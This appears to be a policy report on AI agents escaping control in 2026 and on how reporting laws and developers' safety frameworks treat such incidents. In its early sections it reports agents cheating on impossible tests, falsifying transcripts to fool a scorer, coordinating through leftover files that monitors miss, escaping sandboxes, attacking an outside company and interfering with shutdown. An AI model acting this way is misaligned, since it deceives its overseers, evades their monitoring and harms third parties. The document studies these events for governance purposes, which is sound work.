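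These results support a causal claim, because Vaid assigned the planted records and changed one feature at a time in the main comparisons. The comparison between neighbours is weaker evidence, because agents in a network came to have cheating neighbours partly through the spread itself, and seeing honest teammates fail also raised cheating a little. The number of agents overstates the study's breadth, because the total counts each agent once per round, about four-fifths of that total ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments.

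There are also two possible causes. Vaid thinks that an "accepted" label works as permission, much as people break rules more readily after seeing others do it with approval. But an agent can also learn from a teammate's cheat how to pass a test that no honest program can pass. The labels matter a lot, since agents copied the same cheat far more often when it was labelled "accepted". A third of agents still cheated after a reviewer had rejected the example, which suggests that the method matters too.

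In both the experiments and the July events, agents faced tasks that they could not complete honestly and saw others getting round the rules. But Vaid's agents cheated only on their own problems. They did not divide up work, take risks for one another or attack anybody. The study therefore helps explain how rule-breaking became normal on the message board, but not how it became a joint operation.

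### Coordination without a plan

Agents can begin to coordinate without any shared intention. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication often started when an agent left a note or file in an outside system as a kind of memory for itself. Other agents then found it and used the same place to cooperate. In the AISI exercise, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential that another laboratory's agent had left publicly accessible, so one company's agent helped another's without any agreement between them.

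Persuasion may also be unnecessary. In one of Vaid's experiments, seeing the code was enough to influence agents, and a message from the cheater recommending the cheat had no further effect: 53 of 84 agents cheated with the message and 54 of 84 without it.

The later stages in July did involve something that functioned as intent, since agents assigned one another work and wrote about the "swarm" in their reasoning. This description doesn't depend on whether language models have intentions in the way that people do. Investigators can find a plan by reading messages, but coordination through leftover files may leave no messages, so a monitor that looks only for agents conspiring would miss it.

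If a definition required a common purpose, the July attack would therefore count as loss of control only once it was well advanced. The definition would also exclude groups whose members collectively cause harm by following similar habits. None of the published definitions requires a common purpose, and adding that requirement for multi-agent systems would make them less useful.

### Who is responsible

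The agents often shifted responsibility to one another. One treated another's "GO" as authorisation, and others took their peers' participation as a reason to continue. Many agents can give each other permission in this way without any person who has the right to authorise the action having done so.

Responsibility among people in the July case is easier to assign than the number of agents suggests. OpenAI ran all of them, lowered their safeguards and kept the test going. Others contributed, including the people who created a benchmark with impossible tasks and whoever left Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, but none of them could have shut the agents down. Losing control of the agents does not excuse OpenAI, just as losing control of a car does not excuse a driver who chose to drive drunk. OpenAI is responsible for the decisions it made earlier, while it still had a choice.

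*Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) quotes California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as saying that AI developers have a moral and legal responsibility to ensure that their models do not carry out cyberattacks, even during testing. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in late September. Arthur Goldstuck, a South African technology analyst, argues that only consequences such as prison will make companies behave.

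The AISI exercise is harder to judge. OpenAI made the model, a government institute ran the test and gave incomplete instructions, and another laboratory's agent left the credential exposed. Each party could reasonably blame the others. Such cases will become more common as agents build on whatever they find, and a rule that assumes one operator is in control will fit them badly.

### OpenAI's September escape

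On 18 August, OpenAI announced stronger sandboxes and monitoring. On 20 September, an agent the company was testing on an information-search task gained unauthorised internet access and sent queries to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that this was the first such incident OpenAI had disclosed since the improvements. OpenAI attributed it to a gap in its network restrictions, paused training again and stopped running its most capable models until it had strengthened its systems further.

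The known harm was trivial, and OpenAI published a technical report within five days. Harm that small puts the incident in the Deviation band, with the unwanted eggs. It is far from loss of control under the strict definition, but it counts under the EU Code's broad reading for the same reason the July attack does, which is that the developer could not reliably direct the model to stay off the internet.

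The incident lends some support to both Khlaaf and Hobbhahn. The escape used a gap that better engineering could have closed, as Khlaaf would expect. But OpenAI had just spent weeks looking for such gaps, and an agent on an unrelated task still found one. Three weeks earlier, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) had reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would not swarm and escape from tests.

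The response also shows that a company can lose control of a run and still control its research programme, because it can switch off its best models. This account may be incomplete. The research firm Transluce AI found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and OpenAI had not responded to questions about this when Kahn wrote.

### Anthropic's disclosures and the counts

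Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that an internal deployment of its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access. According to Booth, the company found out when one of its researchers received an email from the model.

As in the July attack, the developer had not detected the breach by watching the system. Here the model's own message revealed it, whereas hardly any of the July agents considered telling a person. Whether this was loss of control depends on the model's instructions and on what else it did. If a researcher had asked it to find a way out and report back, it was following directions at least until it sent the email. If nobody had asked, people learned of the breach only because the model told them. In either case, nothing in Booth's account suggests that Anthropic had difficulty regaining control, so the incident does not meet the strict definition.

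Kahn reports that OpenAI has acknowledged dozens of further incidents from before 20 July, including cyberattacks that affected government websites in the United States and Australia. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* that Altman said in October that the company would disclose more incidents, but none as severe as those already public.

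The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has listed 44 incidents involving the agents of large AI companies. The list covers escapes from tests, falsified results and actions that users did not want. When Mawson wrote in October, the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents since 2022, including deleted databases, unauthorised payments and agents that interfered with shutdown controls.

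Neither figure measures how often people lose control of agents. Both lists mix behaviour that would meet only the broadest definitions with more serious behaviour, and neither includes the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. The totals depend even more on what counts as one incident. OpenAI has disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms, more than either total, but someone compiling a list could reasonably count them as one. The totals also depend on what companies choose to reveal. METR wants companies to track such events systematically and to let outside experts run the models involved and analyse their training data.

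## Which incidents the law requires developers to report

Companies usually decide whether to tell anyone that an agent has escaped from a test. California, New York and the European Union now require some reports, and the wording of their laws determines how serious a loss of control must be before a developer has to report it. After the Hugging Face attack, Booth wrote that no law had required OpenAI to disclose it, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to incidents that could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. Booth is probably right that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the attack, but the statutes also cover one kind of incident that requires only a single injury and another that requires no harm.

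### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of "frontier models" to report any "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. Frontier models are general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines four kinds of critical safety incident.

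| Critical safety incident | Harm required | Does the July attack qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft | A death or bodily injury | No, nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Apparently harm on a catastrophic scale | No, the known damage was far too small |
| Loss of control of a model | A death or bodily injury | No, nobody was hurt |
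| A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the behaviour must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguably |

Booth's figures come from the definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or use of it, will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as theft. The July agents carried out a cyberattack with nobody overseeing them, and they evaded OpenAI's control. The definition covers both kinds of conduct, but the damage was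 far below its thresholds.

These figures do not apply to the separate category for loss of control, where a single injury, such as a broken arm, would be enough. Property damage does not count in that category. If an agent escaped its developer's control and destroyed a company's records, the developer would not have to report the loss of control unless somebody was hurt or the damage was large enough to be catastrophic. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

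SB 53 does not define "loss of control", so a court could have to choose between conflicting published definitions. Suppose a hospital's AI agent ignores an order and injures a patient, and staff switch it off a minute later. The hospital lost control under the broad reading of the EU Code, but not under the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, because staff easily regained control. A developer that wanted to avoid reporting the incident would have reason to prefer the Report's definition.

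### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

Of SB 53's four kinds of reportable incident, only the one involving deception might have covered the July attack. The agents falsified some of their transcripts, but mainly to fool an automated scorer rather than a person. The scorer belonged to OpenAI, so fooling it could count as deceiving the developer, but it is less clear that a scorer is part of a developer's "controls or monitoring". The agents did subvert OpenAI's controls when they got past their isolation, though mostly by exploiting software flaws rather than by deception.

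The statute exempts tests designed to elicit this kind of deception. ExploitGym was designed to elicit attacks on specified programs, and its instructions forbade other ways of getting the flag, so OpenAI would have struggled to rely on the exemption.

The last condition is that the behaviour must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The incident may have met it, since hundreds of agents attacked an outside company for days without their developer noticing, and OpenAI later wrote that its models were reaching a level that could allow real loss of control. But an enforcer would have to explain how the theft of credentials and some private code and data shows a materially greater risk of 50 casualties or a billion-dollar loss. OpenAI therefore had a good but inconclusive argument that it owed California no report.

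The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) contains the same four categories in the same words, but they take effect only on 1 January 2027, so New York's law could not have required a report in July.

### Deadlines and secrecy

California gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) will set the limit at 72 hours. Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and the developer must then alert a suitable authority, such as the police. OpenAI discovered its agents' role on 20 July and announced it the next day, which would have met either ordinary deadline.

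The two deadlines also start at different points. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The difference matters for a company like OpenAI, where staff had seen the message board and the internet access weeks before anyone understood their importance. In California, a company can argue that it has not discovered an incident until someone understands what staff have seen. That argument is weaker in New York, although a court would still have to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's.

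Neither law would have made the attack public. Both exempt the reports from public-records requests, and their reporting sections do not require developers to notify the victim. California will publish anonymised summaries of the reports each year from 2027, and New York from 2028. Large developers must also send California, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The state could learn from these summaries about escapes that did not qualify as incidents, but only if the developer considered them relevant to its assessment.

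### The bill New York's legislature passed

Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said on X that the legislature's version would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack. Booth quotes him as saying that the final version "allows companies to hide events like this". Bores blamed this on lobbying by OpenAI, Bloomberg and the investment firm a16z.

The earlier text, available in the legal database Counsel Stack, defined a "safety incident" to include a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The July attack fits both descriptions, and neither requires deception or an injury. However, the incident also had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in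 damage. The casualty threshold was higher than in the final law.

The earlier version was therefore stronger, as Bores says, but he is wrong to treat the duty to report as certain. Under that version, OpenAI could still have disputed how much the attack revealed about the risk of a disaster. It would have had less to dispute, because nobody would have needed to show that the agents deceived the company. The earlier version was also due to take effect in March 2026, before the attack.

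Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 with plans already in place to rewrite it. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely happened. Legislators secured the 72-hour deadline and the "reasonable belief" standard in return for accepting much of California's language. The New York State Senate's amending bill then replaced the original text. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the maximum penalties fell by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

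The law's Senate sponsor still presents it as stronger than California's. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* cites the faster deadline and a new office, funded by fees on developers, that will enforce the law.

### How high the bar should be

California's legislators wanted to learn about serious risks without burdening smaller companies that are not at the frontier, and they wrote that regulation should balance those risks against the technology's benefits. Because two large states have similar laws, companies also do not have to classify every incident under two definitions.

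The number of incidents may be the best argument for a high reporting threshold. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of sandbox escapes may have occurred over the summer. A small state office that received a full report on each one could easily overlook the few that mattered.

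But if those researchers are right, the official record will omit nearly all the escapes. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank on AI law, told Booth that "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported". Such limited reporting conflicts with SB 53's stated purpose, which is to inform the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks". Injury is a poor test for an emerging risk, because whether an escaped agent hurts anybody depends partly on whose computers it happens to reach. Requiring a short notice for minor escapes and a full report for serious ones would mostly answer the objection about numbers.

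### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
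- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act's reporting duty covers serious harm to property without a billion-dollar minimum, which makes it wider than California's. But it is narrower on deception, because a model deceiving its developer is reportable only if it leads to one of the consequences the Act lists. Companies that sign the Code of Practice also promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days of learning of them. The Hugging Face attack is easier to classify as such a breach than as one of the Act's listed consequences.

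The larger dispute is whether the Act applies to the attack at all, since it exempts research, testing and development before a model's release. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had disclosed that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

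Some lawyers argue that the exemption removes both incidents from the Act's scope because they happened during tests. This argument is strong for the unreleased research model that ran most of the July agents, but weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had not set out to run such a test.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays another argument, which Bloomberg attributes to people familiar with the matter. On this view, the incidents could count as failures to assess risk properly, even though they happened during internal research. The alleged breach would then be the company's poor preparation, so the Commission would not have to prove that the attack was itself a serious incident.

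Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

### The American guidance on control incidents

The US government has a definition that easily covers the July attack, but it is in a voluntary document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. Three agencies published it in October 2026: NIST, which sets technical standards; the NSA, an intelligence agency; and CISA, which is responsible for civilian cybersecurity. "Super intelligence", or SI, is now the government's preferred term for AI.

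An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits an operator has set on their task, or the measures that ensure human oversight. The limits can be implicit. An incident can qualify even if it harms nobody and affects nobody outside the company. The definition does not mention the agents' intent.

An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. If a criminal hides a command in a web page and the invoicing company's agent obeys it by opening the password file, this is not primarily a control incident, because the agent was following instructions. If the agent opens the file on its own initiative, it could be a control incident. In July, some agents acted on a "GO" from another agent. Their actions should count as uninstructed, because that agent was neither their operator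 nor, in any ordinary sense, an adversary.

The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target. The attack on Hugging Face was both, but an agent that made an unauthorised payment might cause only a control incident. The guidance also covers near-misses, which are events that did not become control incidents but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. For example, an attempt to open the password file would be a near-miss if a technical barrier only just stopped it.

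Companies have a good deal of discretion in deciding what counts as "significant." The agencies tell them to set their own criteria and severity scores, and list severity scoring as an area for future work.

The ten recommended practices cover preparation through reporting. Developers should give agents only the access they need, limit communication between agents to intended channels, and expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses often. They should be able to terminate agents quickly, practise their response, and verify containment before restarting. They should also give outsiders a way to report incidents, though this would have been of limited use to Hugging Face in July because the company did not know whose agents were attacking it.

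According to Johnson, the guidance also warns against relying solely on AI systems to monitor agents. Chris Painter, METR's president, had told Congress earlier that month that leading companies rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because people cannot read that much data. The warning is sensible, but following it will require either far more staff or fewer tests. Johnson adds that the agencies want executives to help decide whether to pause or restart a project once they know the risks.

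The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The state laws provide only for notifying the government. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists further work on sharing information about incidents and on clarifying who is responsible among developers, deployers and users.

The federal guidance is voluntary, but it could still become binding through state law. California and New York may each designate a federal guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as their own. If a developer then chooses to follow that document instead of the state's reporting rules, failing to meet its standards violates state law.

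## How safety frameworks word their thresholds for autonomous cyber operations

Unlike reporting laws, which take effect after an incident, safety frameworks are meant to work beforehand. They rely on if-then commitments, in which a developer promises that if a model can do a certain thing, it will add certain safeguards, or stop, before going any further. The developer has to infer what the model can do from tests that only approximate real conditions. Somebody then has to decide whether the results fit the wording of the threshold, and that decision can depend on a single adjective.

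Developers could tie their commitments to something easier to measure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, compares four kinds of threshold in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A limit on the computing power used in training is the simplest to apply, but more computing power does not always mean more danger. A limit on risk, meaning the likelihood and size of the harm, is closest to what people care about, but risk is very hard to estimate. An outcome threshold describes a harmful event, and the developer judges how much the model would help bring it about.

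Most companies instead use capability thresholds for cyber, which track danger better than computing-power thresholds and are easier to test than risk thresholds. The Forum suggests using computing power to identify the models that need a closer look, then comparing each one with an earlier model to see whether it is materially more capable.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. High covers abilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Critical covers abilities that create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

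A model reaches the framework's High threshold if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". One way to do this is to automate whole operations against targets that are "reasonably hardened". Another is to automate the work of finding and exploiting "operationally relevant" flaws, which presumably means ones that a real attacker could use. A hardened target is a system that has been made more difficult to attack, for example by installing updates promptly and switching off unneeded services.

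A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls this level "pretty vague". It also objects that AI might enormously increase what human hackers can do before it automates anything, in which case the threshold would be reached too late. The wording partly addresses this second objection, since "including" introduces the two kinds of automation and a model that removed a bottleneck in some other way could still count, but reading it this way makes the level even vaguer.

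In late 2025, OpenAI explained more plainly that a model would reach its High level if it could develop working zero-day exploits that attack well-defended systems remotely, or if it could "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. The second criterion no longer requires automation, which largely answers the objection, but the first is hard to distinguish from part of the Critical level.

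A model reaches Critical if it passes either of two tests.

- **The zero-day test.** With suitable tools but without human intervention, the model can find unknown flaws and build working exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems".
- **The novel-attack test.** The model can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from beginning to end, "given only a high level desired goal".

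The zero-day test and the novel-attack test measure different abilities. Finding a flaw and building an exploit for it are preparations for an attack, so a model could pass the zero-day test without entering anybody's network. A model could also pass the novel-attack test without a zero-day exploit, perhaps by using stolen passwords and a supplier's carelessness in a combination that no attacker had tried.

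Only the novel-attack test describes an autonomous cyber operation, meaning a multi-stage attack that an AI system plans and carries out without step-by-step human direction. The public therefore can't tell from a developer's Critical label alone whether a model can carry out an attack or only supply the exploits for one.

### What each level requires

| Level | During development | Before large-scale internal use | Before external release |
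|---|---|---|---|
| High | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard | Safeguards against a misaligned model, at the High standard | Safeguards against misuse, at the High standard |
| Critical | A halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls for this level, and then safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk | As during development | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk |

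The High row leaves a gap that matters for the July attack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) confirms that the company had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, as High. At that level, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment only for "large-scale internal deployment", and it is doubtful whether a benchmark run counts as a deployment. OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had concentrated on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

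The halt at Critical lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" a suitable standard. That wording alone would let development resume as soon as the standard was written down, but other passages also require safeguards that work during development, whatever the plans for release. Even so, OpenAI bears the cost of a halt, and it both writes the standard and judges whether it has met it. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders can accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

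OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, it had evidence that its Astra model might have reached Critical, but it had not yet updated the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that day that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave Astra the first Critical rating, using the two tests from 2025.

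*Path to Astra* also partly fills in the missing standard. It states that safeguards for a model of this kind must cover both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, and that the second danger applies inside the company as well as after release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the internal measures: stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, monitoring of everything it does, and an alignment test it must pass before staff may use it. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* was organising the safeguards by stage, starting with sandboxes during research. These documents give more detail than the single line in the framework, but they describe what OpenAI did for one model and do not require it to do the same for the next.

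OpenAI's commitments also depend partly on what its competitors do. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

### OpenAI's second set of thresholds

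OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), for meeting its legal duties in California and the European Union. It sorts cyber abilities into three tiers. A Tier 1 model offers roughly what an attacker could already find in public sources, or gives material technical help with known methods. Tier 2 reuses the wording of the High threshold, and Tier 3 repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word.

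The surrounding text differs more than the tiers do. This document covers incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so the two documents attach nearly the same capability description to very different scales of harm. It also does not commit OpenAI to a halt at Tier 3, a stricter commitment that appears only in the voluntary framework. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI will not deploy the model until it has added further safeguards.

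### Anthropic has no cyber threshold

The Forum's report, published on 13 February 2026, lists a "Cyber Operations" threshold for Anthropic, which replaced its whole policy eleven days later. The threshold covers the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks, for example by discovering new chains of zero-day exploits or running extensive intrusions that are hard to detect.

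Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, one concerns automated research and development, and none concerns cyberattacks. The policy's change list includes nothing on cyber for the smaller revisions since February, so Anthropic presumably removed the cyber threshold in the February rewrite.

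For each threshold, the new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't, because it thinks the world might be less safe if a careful developer paused while others carried on. It has also stopped listing the exact controls that future models will need, an approach it now considers "overly rigid". It prefers that developers make a strong argument for safety instead.

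Anthropic restricts its models' hacking ability by means other than a threshold. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that Anthropic's generally available models block most cyber work, and that security professionals can apply for one of three levels of wider access. Since Anthropic already treats its models as dangerous enough to restrict, a threshold resembling High might add little. A level like Critical could add more, because it mainly concerns what a developer owes the public while the model is still in the laboratory, which restrictions on customers don't address. Anthropic could also loosen those restrictions without breaking its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

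A developer whose safety framework has no cyber threshold may still have to assess cyber risk under the law. SB 53, for example, includes cyberattacks in its definition of catastrophic risk, and Anthropic says it addresses such statutes in separate compliance documents.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

The Forum recorded both companies' wording as it stood in January 2026. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework had one cyber threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". This wording does not mention automation, zero-day exploits or how well protected the target is.

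Meta had three thresholds, all of which describe outcomes.

- **Cyber 1** is the automated compromise, from beginning to end, of a company-sized network that follows best practice. Meta's example is a network with every update installed and multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.
- **Cyber 2** is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-day flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them.
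- **Cyber 3** is widespread economic damage through fraud and scams on a large scale. This need not involve breaking into a computer at all.

The Forum's table does not list what each company must do when a model reaches one of these levels. In general, the Forum describes thresholds as the point at which a developer must assess the model further or strengthen safeguards, and sometimes restrict development or release.

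### From autonomy to uplift, and partly back

Some of the earliest thresholds were about what a model could do alone. Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, included a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, which roughly means the ability to survive, spread and obtain resources without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint, meaning that reaching it would lead to more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. The company had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not justify those safeguards.

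OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it broke up a category called Model Autonomy. It kept self-improvement among the abilities it tracks closely. It moved autonomous replication, along with the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without direction, to a list of research topics, because it did not yet understand those threats well enough to set thresholds.

Meanwhile, developers were paying more attention to uplift, the help that a model gives to a human attacker. Uplift has practical advantages as a basis for thresholds because the attacker and the motive are familiar from ordinary crime, and researchers can measure the effect by comparing a group that has the model with a group that doesn't.

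The Forum reports that the industry has converged on two core thresholds. One is "non-expert uplift", where a model enables people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks. The other is the "autonomous cyberattack", where a model carries out an entire attack without human intervention. The second is treated separately because a fully autonomous system could attack many targets at once without stopping, whereas a criminal gang is limited by the number of skilled people it can recruit and by their need for sleep.

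The members' own wording shows less agreement than this. Amazon's threshold concerns what a moderately skilled attacker could do with a model's help, and Google DeepMind's concerns only uplift. OpenAI's and Meta's thresholds describe automated attacks and mention no human attacker. The table leaves out thresholds on which members disagree, so the frameworks may differ even more.

Microsoft and OpenAI use similar phrases in their thresholds but differ on who must carry out the attack. Microsoft's highest level includes a model that enables an expert, well-resourced attacker to carry out "novel and effective strategies against hardened targets". OpenAI's novel-attack test also refers to novel strategies and hardened targets, but requires the model to do the work itself. A model that is very good at helping attackers but poor at operating independently would therefore reach Microsoft's level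 but might not meet OpenAI's test.

OpenAI's legal framework also moves partly towards uplift. Its Tier 2 describes "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", and the automation that defined High becomes one way to provide that uplift.

Thresholds based on uplift have two weaknesses. First, the Forum concedes that most frameworks concentrate on low-skilled attackers and barely cover highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although these may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's highest level is an exception. Second, uplift presupposes an attacker. In July nobody was trying to break into Hugging Face with OpenAI's help, so there was no attacker to uplift. A cyber threshold that covers only help to attackers does not cover an agent that attacks on its own initiative, however capable the agent is.

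OpenAI has since brought autonomy back, though more in its safeguards than in its thresholds. The 2025 framework already warned that a model able to act alone for long periods and get past sandboxes or monitoring could prevent OpenAI from tracking all its other risks. In 2026 OpenAI made unauthorised action one of the two dangers that safeguards for a Critical model must cover. Yet "without human intervention" in the Critical threshold still means only that nobody has to help the model, so an attack ordered by a criminal could also meet it.

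A March 2026 proposal creates a category for "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents". An agent belongs to it only if it can both attack computer systems and keep operating without people. OpenAI's framework treats these abilities separately, so a model that built excellent exploits but could not stay on task for more than an hour could be Critical under the zero-day test without fitting the proposed category.

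### One model under three frameworks

Suppose a developer tests a model on copies of ten company networks, all fully updated and using multi-factor login. The developer tells it only to steal the payroll file. It succeeds in six, using known methods. In each of the six, it stops once to ask which of two servers looks more valuable, and a staff member tells it. In a separate test on ten well-protected programs, it finds previously unknown flaws in two, a web browser and a mail server, and builds working exploits without help.

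| Threshold | Does the model reach it? | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Very probably | Automating either whole operations or the exploitation of flaws is enough |
| OpenAI, Critical, zero-day test | Probably not | Whether two programs are "many", and whether these two are "critical systems" |
| OpenAI, Critical, novel-attack test | Probably not | Whether known methods in a new order are "novel" |
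| Meta, Cyber 1 | Probably | Whether an attack with one human answer is still "automated" |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Unclear | Whether the exploits are "reliable", and whether defenders would patch the flaws first |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | The tests cannot settle it | Who would use the model, and how much damage they would do |

The same results put the model below OpenAI's highest level and probably at one of Meta's. Whether Meta's framework is stricter overall depends on what each company then has to do.

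"Many" can mean a number or a proportion, and neither measures danger well. A flaw in one popular browser could expose more than a billion people, while flaws in fifty obscure programs might expose hardly anyone. The phrase "critical systems" could correct for this if it refers to how much people depend on the software, but if it refers to hospitals and power stations, the browser may not count.

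"Hardened" is just as flexible. Meta's example helps here, because the test networks match it exactly. OpenAI requires "reasonably hardened" targets for High and "hardened" ones for Critical, so the Critical targets should presumably be better protected, but OpenAI does not specify by how much. An assessor who thinks a hardened network must have staff watching for intruders would disregard all six successes. The Forum acknowledges that there is little agreement on security best practices. The meaning also changes over time, because defenders use AI to find and repair flaws too, and a network that was well protected in 2025 may be an easy target now.

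The model's one question to staff is a problem for any strict reading of "without human intervention". If it had asked the same question in the test of the ten programs, it would have failed the zero-day test however good its exploits were. But in *Path to Astra* OpenAI paraphrases the condition as "without a person guiding each step", which a model that needs one answer in a long attempt would easily meet. The Forum likewise describes most frameworks as covering attacks that are "fully, or mostly, automated". An engineer could also change the rating without changing the model, by adding an instruction to choose the larger server so that the model would not need to ask.

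Google DeepMind's wording avoids all three terms but requires a forecast of harm. In an invented example, a model gives each of 1,000 unskilled criminals an extra 1% chance of carrying out an attack that costs $500 million. The expected harm rises by 1,000 × 0.01 × $500 million, or $5 billion. If unskilled people cannot use the model, and it gives the same extra 1% to only ten expert groups, the rise is $50 million. Any real estimate would depend on similar assumptions about attackers, which tests of the model alone cannot supply. The advantage of this wording is that the estimate concerns harm, which is the reason for having a threshold.

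Clearer definitions would help with some of this. The Forum recommends that companies agree on what "significant" uplift and "state of the art" security mean. But if a threshold is a published number, a developer could train or test a model to stay just below it, and a number that suits this year's software may be useless next year. To deal with this, OpenAI sets test scores in advance as warning signs and bases the rating itself on an overall judgement of the evidence. That is sensible, provided that the developer publishes its reasoning, because outsiders otherwise can't tell whether it weighed the evidence carefully or chose the rating that suited it.

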